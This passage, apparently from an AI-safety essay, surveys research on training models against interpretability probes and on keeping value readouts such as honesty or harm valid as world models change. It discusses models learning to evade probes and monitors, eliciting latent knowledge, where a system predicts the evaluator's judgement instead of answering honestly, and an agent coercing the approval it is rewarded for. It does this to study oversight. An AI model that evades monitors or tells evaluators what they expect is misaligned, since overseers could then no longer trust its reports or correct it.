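*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) likewise used probes on the base model's features, here to reward the model for retracting or correcting false claims. The paper attributes 10% of the reduction in hallucinations to the trained model itself hallucinating less, and 35% to placing the corrections inside the answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes as monitors while the model was writing.

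### The dispute over training on model internals

Some people in AI safety think developers should never train on interpretability signals, because a model may learn to evade auditing tools without behaving any better. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in a March 2025 post of that name. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that finding a concept in a model and punishing the model for using it may not remove the concept, because the model can rotate it or spread it over many directions instead.

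In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for this research, noting that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour and that whether internal measures break more easily than external ones is an empirical question. Internal measures might also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. And training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe doesn't have to be unbeatable if behaving well is easier than evading it.

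Commenters on the post reply that safety depends on having a detector that played no part in training. Someone who trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and after that its activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may just have become harder to read, and there is no deeper level left to check. One commenter expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another fails.

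*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports results that bear on Nanda's guesses. He expected that people could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and they could. He worried more that regularly refitting the probe might train models whose representations are hard to probe at all. This mostly didn't happen in the harmfulness experiments, which lasted only 50 model updates, though some later layers became harder to read when the probe was retrained. Nanda also guessed that refitting would make the training more effective, and it clearly did.

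That is good evidence against the claim that training on a probe always destroys the ability to monitor. It is much weaker evidence about long, large-scale training, because the runs were short, changed only a small set of added weights, and included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Nanda thinks repeated refitting will eventually break probing, and 50 updates can't rule that out. Cundy and Gleave's results also call for caution, since modest changes to the training setup determined whether a model became honest or evasive.

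The commenters' demand for an independent detector seems right whichever side of the argument is correct. In the frozen runs, harmful compliance remained substantial even when probe loss was zero, so the score used in training is not evidence that the training worked. The developer needs labelled cases and at least one detector that are not used in training or in choosing which version to keep.

### Reward and value heads in a world model

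Another commenter notes that a reward model, which scores answers for training chat assistants, is basically a probe on a network's last layer. The effect on the readout depends on the training target. The harm probes above trained the model towards low scores, regardless of the truth. Training a reward model, or an agent's reward head, makes its scores more accurate, so the representation changes in ways that help the readout.

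Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent of this kind, DreamerV3. An encoder turns each observation into a state s, and a sequence model predicts the states that would follow from different actions. From each state, the world model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The prediction part of its loss is

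−ln p(observation | s) − ln p(reward | s) − ln p(continue | s)

Two further loss terms keep the states predictable. The whole world model trains on the combined loss, so errors in reward prediction also change the encoder. The value head, here called the *critic*, trains separately on the same states.

Hafner and colleagues tried blocking DreamerV3's reward and value errors from changing the representation, and separately blocking its reconstruction errors. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A representation that learns mainly to describe the world can evidently support a good reward head.

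*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the simplest version of joint training, in which features z and linear reward weights w learn together and w·z predicts the reward. The reward term then leaves the features free to move. For any invertible matrix A, replacing z by Az and w by (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same predictions, since

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Az) = w·z

Changing the representation from z to Az does no harm as long as the model and the head both keep learning. If someone freezes the head's weights w before the change, the head will compute w·Az, which may be quite different from w·z.

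### Freezing a head while the encoder keeps learning

Suppose that a value head reads only the first number of a state. State G, worth 1, sits at (1, 0), and state N, worth 0, sits at (0, 1). The encoder then rotates both clockwise while the head stays frozen:

| Rotation | Value given to G | Value given to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Past 45°, the agent prefers the worthless state. If the decoder keeps training with the encoder, the reconstructed images still look right and don't show the problem.

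A frozen reward head can do damage more slowly. The value head learns from predicted rewards, so errors in those rewards carry over into its value estimates. DreamerV3 discounts each later step by a factor of 0.997, so an error of 0.01 in every predicted reward could shift a value estimate by as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.997) ≈ 3.3. An error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. If the agent can, a positive error biases it toward prolonging the episode and a negative error toward ending it.

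If the encoder keeps training on real rewards through the frozen head, the head's loss penalises any change that makes the head less accurate. Shen and colleagues' frozen face classifier worked this way. Without that loss, the head can become inaccurate as the encoder changes, like any probe trained on an earlier version of a model.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap took this into account when designing Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). They first train the world model on video, then add reward and policy heads while continuing the video training. In the last phase they freeze the shared network and train only the policy and value heads on imagined play. They note in a footnote that training the whole network in this phase helps slightly, but that the prediction, policy and reward losses then have to stay on to preserve their functions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable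 World Models* (2026) separates the steps more strictly. It trains the reward head on a frozen world model, then freezes that head too before training the policy.

Freezing the representation keeps the head valid but can leave the agent unable to represent anything new. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) adapted a Dreamer 4-type model to a mix of familiar and new tasks, using recordings of random actions. When they retrained only the part that predicts the next state, the model's video predictions on the ten new tasks were 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the predictions were 2.7 decibels better than that baseline. An agent that must learn about new environments will therefore sometimes need a new encoder, and its heads will have to be retrained with it or tested again.

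These agents avoid one danger of training against a probe, which is that the encoder learns to represent states as better than they are. In DreamerV3, the loss for maximizing returns updates only the *actor*, the network that chooses actions, so it doesn't train the encoder to do this. The actor can still learn to seek out states that the reward head overrates.

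## When the new model no longer has the old concept

Retraining a reward head along with a new encoder, like the other repairs, assumes that the encoder still represents whatever the head was meant to reward. But a world model can change its *ontology*, the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. An old concept may then correspond to several new ones, to part of one, or to nothing. Rotating or refitting the readout can't help until someone decides what it should respond to.

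*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If a quantum model of physics replaces its classical one, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the goal is undefined.

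A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, which keep the same format when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world outside the agent. The inputs only stand in for that world, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc uses small models with a finite set of states. An action moves the model from one state to another, and each state produces an observation. The goal is a function U that assigns a value to each state of the old model, so U is a readout of that state.

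To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ gives a probability for each old state o, and the value of s is the average

V(s) = Σ φ(o|s)·U(o)

A good map lets each model simulate the other:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ.
2. Let the old model predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse.
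4. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.

The same has to work in the other direction, and both models should also expect similar observations. With T for a model's table of transitions under an action, A for its table of observations, and subscripts 0 and 1 for old and new, the search minimises

Σ [ D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The sum runs over actions, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each observation term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The terms here follow the paper's description in words.)

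The search needs no labels and no reference inputs. It relies entirely on the structure of the two models.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search from random starting points, and the table shows the best φ from ten runs. The last two columns give the value of each new cell when the goal is the right end (de Blanc's original goal) and when it is the second cell.

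| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end is preserved. The agent can see when it is at an end, so a map that represented an end and a middle cell as the same place would predict the wrong observation.

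The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, and the old model simulates it badly. A step right from there takes the agent to new cell 4. In the old model, the same step starts in old cell 2 or 3 and arrives in old cell 3 or 4. Translating that result back gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc notes that the two maps come close to undoing each other. This is true of the end cells, but translating the new middle cell into the old model and back returns the middle cell with a probability of only 0.28.

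If the goal is old cell 2, an agent that can reach new cell 2 will still go there, because new cell 2 is worth 1. The middle cell's value of 0.503 matters when the agent must choose, for example, between reaching the middle cell for certain and a 40% chance of reaching new cell 2. It would choose the middle cell, as if that cell had about a 50% chance of being the right one. But no observation could show whether the middle cell "really" is old cell 2. The 0.503 comes from how well the models simulate each other, which may have nothing to do with why the designer chose the second cell.

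Structure can also provide no basis for choosing how to translate a goal. If the corridor were a ring of identical cells, every rotation of the map would score equally well, so a goal on one cell would have no unique translation. Rule and O'Leary's readouts on a circular track could all shift together for the same reason.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. De Blanc leaves models with continuous states, such as neural networks, for later work.

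### Concepts that any adequate model must contain

De Blanc's method returns the best map it can find, however poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's concept must be present in another. They consider two models that predict the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a *latent*, a variable that it infers instead of observing. With Λ for the old model's latent and Λ′ for the new one's, there are three conditions:

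- *Agreement:* both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation:* once the latent is known, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The latent explains everything that the two have in common. This has to hold for Λ in the old model and for Λ′ in the new one.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called *natural*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Λ is a function of Λ′ for every latent Λ′ that the new model might use if and only if Λ is natural.

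The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Since the models agree on X₁ and X₂, the equality f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) also holds in the new model. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of Λ′ determines a single value of Λ.

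For the other half, suppose the new model uses X₁ itself as its latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. If Λ has to be a function of every permitted latent, it has to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Given the temperature, knowing the exact motions in one region barely helps predict those in the other, so mediation nearly holds. Any later model that accounts for what the two regions share must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no variable of that name.

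If the old model's latent had instead been the temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first region, it would still satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because the second region contains no information about that molecule's position. A new model could leave the position out and explain the link between the regions just as well. It might also include the position, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

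There is also an approximate version. If the new latent's mediation error is ε_med, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, then Λ′ leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The old concept is whether heads or tails won in the first batch, and the new latent is the coin's bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, so the limit is about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

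A natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone, and many pairs of observables don't meet this condition. Even when a natural latent exists, the proof shows only that there is a function from Λ′ to Λ. Someone still has to find that function, and it may not be linear, which a probe would require it to be.

### When the new model predicts better

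The agreement condition leaves room for updates that improve predictions, because the old and new models only have to agree on X₁ and X₂, which the owner of the readout can choose. For example, a model of atoms predicts many things that an older theory of heat cannot. As long as both give the same probabilities for thermometer readings in two distant parts of a room, they can disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to make their concepts last, by choosing ones that are natural over something the current theory already predicts correctly.

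A model can also predict better just because it has seen more evidence. In the exact case, this preserves redundancy, because f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) has probability 1 and conditioning on more evidence doesn't change that.

Problems arise when the new model corrects the old one about the chosen pair. For example, the new model might include a partition that sometimes insulates one half of the room from the other. The thermometers may then differ, and "the temperature of the room" could refer to either of two temperatures. The owner can restore agreement by choosing two places on the same side of the partition, but has to decide which side's temperature the readout was meant to measure.

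*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that a small correction to a model can greatly change its natural latent. In its example, the two variables are a random million-bit message sent into a data channel and the channel's output. One model assigns nearly all its probability to the channel copying the message perfectly, and the other to the output being unrelated noise. Each assigns the other possibility a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models is only about 50 bits. Yet the latents differ by a million bits, because the message itself is very nearly a natural latent under the first model, while the natural latent under the second is empty, with a mediation error of less than a billionth of a bit.

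In the first model, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) holds almost certainly, but 50 bits of evidence for an exception would bring it to even odds. Nielsen and colleagues constructed classifiers with nearly identical predictions but unrelated representations, and their construction also relied on the Kullback–Leibler divergence being small despite a large difference.

Some readers of the post reply that a big change of concepts is right here. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists abandon one theory of the brain for another, even though the paper contains far less information than a brain. Another reply is that a sensible agent would keep two hypotheses about the channel, each with its own concepts and probability. That seems right for this example, but it doesn't help someone whose readout depends on the concept the agent has just given up.

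The post describes a partial repair, another way of constructing latents under which the two models agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. A later addition extends this to other cases, with a limit that loosens as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers another partial repair. It considers a weighted average of several models, for instance of stock prices. If one latent, such as overall market conditions, stays natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural in each of the models. The test would fail if one of the models just returned random prices. The owner of a readout could in principle apply this to an old and a new model by checking whether the same concept stays natural as the weight moves from one to the other.

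The approximations involve a trade-off even without disagreement. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) works out this trade-off for two variables with bell-shaped distributions. Even if the two are almost identical, knowing only one of them leaves at least half a bit of uncertainty about a latent that explains everything they share. Allowing the latent to leave some of the connection unexplained reduces that uncertainty.

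### Concepts that could continue in several ways

Many value-relevant concepts probably carry over to a new model less cleanly than temperature does. Even temperature is less simple than it looks, according to the researcher Stuart Armstrong in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The old idea of hot and cold has split into two modern concepts, one in physics, which defines temperature by how energy changes with entropy, and one in the neuroscience of how warmth feels. Someone who wants a room to be "warm" may mean either, and the two can differ, as when a person with a fever feels cold in a physically warm room.

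Armstrong calls the breakdown of old concepts *model splintering*, and extending them to the new model *concept extrapolation*. In a post on a *model splintering formalism*, a model consists of features, the environments they describe, and a probability distribution. The features of a simple gas model are pressure, volume and temperature, and the distribution describes how they are related. A model of atoms has different features, but if all the atoms are of one type, averaging over them recovers the old gas law, and the change is a pure refinement. With several types of atom, the averages may differ from what the old law predicts, in which case the new model also exposes errors in the old one.

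If a concept could be extended in several ways, the system should notice this and work out what those ways are. In Armstrong's example, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system trained on these images could be responding to the faces or to the words. Once it can alter the text, it can produce an unsmiling face with the word "happy" on it, for which the two interpretations give different answers.

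Unlabelled data can narrow down the enormous number of possible interpretations. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, where the labelled examples contain only two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single curve of either digit would also predict the label. If many unlabelled images then show a zero above a one, the system needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it needs a different distinction.

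For a harm probe, the unlabelled data would be requests on which two candidate meanings of "harmful" disagree. Cao and colleagues used harmless requests written to look harmful, which fit this description because they separated the content of a request from the model's inclination to refuse.

When nobody knows which candidate interpretation is right, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose plan A scores 100 on one interpretation and 1 on the other, while plan B scores 40 on both. Plain addition ranks A higher, by 101 to 80. Adding logarithms ranks the plans by the product of their scores, which puts B ahead by 1,600 to 100. In the five-cell corridor, a cautious agent with a goal on the second cell would prefer new cell 2, which counts under any interpretation, to the doubtful middle cell.

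The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that any concept can be extended to new situations in absurdly many ways. If someone wants a high bank balance, the evidence so far fits both "I always want it high" and "I want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that". Because the blockchain keeps growing, the world is always reaching new situations where readings like these diverge. Combining the readings cautiously also fails, because after the switch, whatever is good under one is bad under the other.

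Armstrong accepts that combining candidates doesn't work for opposites, but argues that a real wish for a reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does. Without such a trace, the system should ignore the reversal, as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a law of nature will flip next Tuesday. This deals with the blockchain but not with harder cases. Filan contrasts the growth of the blockchain with a change that switches off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong acknowledges that it takes human judgement to see that only the second matters, but this judgement is part of what the system is supposed to extend.

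Armstrong doesn't claim to have a theory of when extrapolation works. The formalism is general enough to include examples where it succeeds and where it fails, and Armstrong expects experiments to be more informative than theory. The evidence in the interview comes mostly from image classification and history, such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The history is weak support because people decided at each step which extension was right.

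### Labels for things people cannot observe

People can settle which candidate they mean only if they can tell the cases apart. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a system to report what it believes about things that its questioners cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser scanner to a person. The person and the drone have the same measurements, but only the drone can infer the shapes and distances of objects from the laser data. The person therefore cannot directly reward correct answers about what the laser shows.

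The developers have to reward answers that an evaluator believes to be correct. A system can earn that reward by reporting its own beliefs or by predicting the evaluator's. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who judges whether programs are correct:

| Program | Engineer's judgement | Honest answer | Answer that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
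| Obvious bug, in training | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle bug, after training | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

The first two rows give no reason to prefer either kind of system, and more examples like them won't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, likewise explains that if the training answers contain no mistakes, training cannot distinguish a system that tells the truth from one that says what the questioner thinks is true.

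Mistakes in the training answers do more harm if a system can learn to predict them. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. An engineer who mislabels a random 10% of programs does little harm to honesty, because the most likely label for any program is still the correct one. But if the engineer overlooks every bug in which two processes interfere with each other, a system that can recognise these bugs gets more reward for calling the affected programs correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this, every system that always gives the best-rewarded answer is dishonest.

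A language model used to label data for a probe can make errors, such as those Kramár and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the errors are random, a probe trained on enough of the labels can still learn the correct boundary. If they share a recognisable feature, a more capable probe will reproduce them more faithfully.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It concludes that training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. The main assumptions are:

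- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system is never wrong about its own observations.
- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe.
- The evaluator makes a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is *indifferent* between all systems that give the best answers in training.

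In their proof, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both favour the same answers in training, but they favour different ones when the evaluator is wrong. The training method might therefore produce a system that pursues the second goal.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, that the training method is indifferent between an honest system and one that predicts the evaluator. A method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce honesty with certainty. A method might escape this by favouring honest systems for some reason other than reward, for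 instance if reporting a belief is simpler than working out what a person would think of it. Nobody can assume that, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is.

Better evaluation helps only up to a point. Some hidden facts can be observed later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. Developers could similarly train systems on programs whose bugs were found only after years of use. This would rule out systems that miss whatever the original engineer missed, but not systems that predict the judgments of a better-informed evaluator who still misses some things.

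No one seems to have published a reply to the paper yet. Earlier attempts to solve the problem ran into similar obstacles. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for solutions attracted 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 to 56 of them. The center grouped the main types of proposals by their counterexamples and found that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

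Reading a model's activations might distinguish a system that reports its beliefs from one that predicts an evaluator, since the two should differ internally. Friedl and colleagues name interpretability as a direction for practical work. But a probe trained on human labels is subject to the same ambiguity as the system. If the model represents both "this is true" and "people would call this true", labels from cases where the two coincide do not determine which one the probe tracks. Negated statements exposed a problem of this kind in Laubrock's truth probes, but only because people know which negated statements are true. There is no such test set for facts that people cannot check.

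A concept that satisfies redundancy is easier to check because people can judge it from one observable and test the readout against the other. This check works only if the two judgements fail in different ways, since a misconception that affects both will make them agree on the wrong answer.

Friedl and colleagues leave aside the case where the system no longer has the variable that the question is about, and ask what an honest answer would be. In the corridor, suppose someone who still believes there are four cells asks the agent whether it is in the second one while it is standing in the new middle cell. Both "yes" and "no" would mislead. A useful answer would explain that there are now five cells and let the person decide which of them count as the second, but a readout that returns a single score cannot give that answer.

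## Keeping value-relevant concepts anchored as a world model grows

A language model changes mostly when its developer trains a new version, whereas an agent that learned continually would change all the time. Any readout used to evaluate the agent's plans would have to stay correct through these changes. A concept such as honesty or harm is *anchored* if its readout still responds to the same thing in the world after the changes.

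### Thought assessors

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes this problem for *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI with general abilities that learns by reinforcement learning similar to the brain's. In January 2026 he revised a long series of posts on the subject and summarised the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

In Byrnes's design, a world model learns from experience and generates thoughts, including plans. Small trained models called *thought assessors* take the world model's activity as input and score each thought. Byrnes suggests that in the brain they predict reactions such as salivation or goosebumps. An AI's programmers could choose other targets, such as "this plan involves me being honest" or "nobody gets hurt in this plan". Each assessor is a readout of the world model, and together they serve as a value head because the agent carries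 out plans whose combined scores are high.

The assessors need labelled examples. The programmers could show the system videos and mark the moments when one person deceives another, but that teaches it to recognise deception by others. Byrnes warns that an AI that disliked all deception, not just its own, could be very dangerous, presumably because it might try to stop people from deceiving each other. Labelling the AI's own actions avoids this, but those labels can't distinguish lying from getting caught lying.

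### Freezing or refreshing the assessors

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a concept as a bundle of associations that changes as the system learns and thinks. If the programmers freeze the assessors once they work, while the world model keeps learning, an assessor may therefore come to respond to something else. The old concept may also no longer apply clearly. For instance, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. If the world model replaces a confused concept with better ones, the new ones may start with no value attached, and the agent could become indifferent to things it valued under the old concept.

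If the programmers keep refreshing the assessors, they need more labels or rewards, and the assessors will learn the mistakes in those too. An agent rewarded for human approval may find that forcing people to approve works as well as earning their approval. Byrnes sees no good general solution to this dilemma.

A partial solution is to update an assessor only when the evidence is reliable. Byrnes thinks human compassion works roughly like this. The brain learns what another person's suffering looks like when people are physically present, and it doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. For an honesty readout, this would mean refitting it only on statements that someone can check, though it would still have to generalise to statements that nobody can check.

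Byrnes's summary of the revision gives four reasons to doubt that reading the world model directly would avoid the problem. People may not be able to understand a given entry at all, and there could be millions of entries. The developers would have to keep pausing the system to analyse what had changed, and a competitor that didn't pause would get ahead.

A commenter on the 2025 post is more hopeful, because Claude Opus already reasons well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, and because people learn much of their morality from culture, which a predictive model can learn too. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that language models do well on strange scenarios partly because their training text is full of science fiction, and that a truly new situation would be as unfamiliar to them as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. Byrnes also regards language models as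 very different from an agent that learns mainly from reward, because most of their abilities come from imitating people. If that is right, evidence from language model probes, good or bad, is only a rough guide to such an agent.

### Why good concepts might persist

The hopeful answer is that a capable model needs good concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a testable version of this idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

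Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of the ten picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%. They found that better language models scored higher.

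On this argument, a model that predicts human writing well must represent honesty in some way, because that writing is full of lies, suspicion and broken trust. If capable models converge, that representation will keep roughly the same relations to neighbouring concepts from one model to the next, and a map between the models or a few labels will be enough to find it again. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives a reason to expect this for some concepts. A person's general honesty may come close to meeting the theorem's redundancy condition because it leaves traces in many separate statements, but the honesty of one particular statement may leave only one trace and so fail the condition.

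*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. The evidence is also more favourable for readouts than the debate about pictures and text suggests, because an update usually replaces one language model with another. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) criticises the convergence hypothesis, but reports that six language models from different families agreed closely on which captions of the same kind of object were most alike, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

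### What the evidence for convergence supports

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores can rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. Wider models have more dimensions in which to match by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times, find a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and convert the real score s to

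(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

One measure they corrected in this way, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. After the correction, the correlation between its score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

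That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

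A second criticism is that the shared structure is coarse. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the share of matching neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many items, each model's nearest neighbours are very close matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a car of the same make for the language model. The score stayed steady when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so scale can't explain the whole difference.

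Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not keep getting closer to vision models as their results on reasoning benchmarks improved. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to poor captions. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its match with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics benchmark did not correlate significantly with the match. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also reports that correcting for noisy captions changes which models match best and the trend with size.

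Models also agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave a matching neighbour less credit if the two models placed it at different relative distances. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the average score between vision and language models fell to 39% of its value without the penalty. When a 1% difference removed about as much, the score fell to 6%, and the advantage of larger models shrank. A linear probe's threshold depends on distances, so its ranking may carry over when its threshold does not, as Shire and Kim found for harm probes.

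A probe may also read from dimensions or layers where models share little structure. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of what vision and language models shared, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120. A probe that relies on weaker directions may therefore not work on another model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they converge mostly in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. Untrained models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. Honesty depends on how an answer relates to what the model represents as true, so it may belong to the part that converges less.

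Close agreement would still not settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. If an animal's "horse" signal also fires for cows seen in the dark, the signal could mean either "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Two models could share the same mixed concept and match perfectly. The paper suggests looking at how the system uses a representation in its tasks. For an honesty probe, that means intervening on the representation as well as measuring similarity.

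Byrnes raises a different objection, which is more about the world than the models. To judge whether a new technology is good, an agent has to judge the future in which people use it, and the natural concepts of that future may differ from today's. This could happen even if models converged on the best description of the present world.

### Value concepts across training and scale

Few studies seem to follow moral or value concepts across pretraining checkpoints and model sizes. The picture-and-caption experiments test objects and scenes, so they are weak evidence about concepts like honesty or consent.

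The closest evidence comes from work comparing truth and refusal directions before and after post-training, and from Ge and colleagues' tracking of features through pretraining, which did not focus on moral concepts. This evidence does not establish whether a small model's concept of honesty covers the same cases as a much larger model's.

A direct study would run the same honesty test on many checkpoints and several model sizes. It would need hard cases, such as statements that are true but misleading, because models could give the same results on obvious lies even if their concepts of honesty matched only roughly.

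### An honesty readout over ten updates

Suppose a company has a probe that detects when its assistant says something it doesn't believe. The company labels answers as in the MASK benchmark, by whether what the assistant says under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. It has to collect new answers from each new model. It keeps some prompts out of every refit as a permanent test set. On the first model, the probe's AUC is 0.99.

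The ten updates below are invented. The last column applies if the company ignores the suggested methods and only carries the first probe along, and each update preserves 97% of the amount by which the probe's AUC exceeds 0.5.

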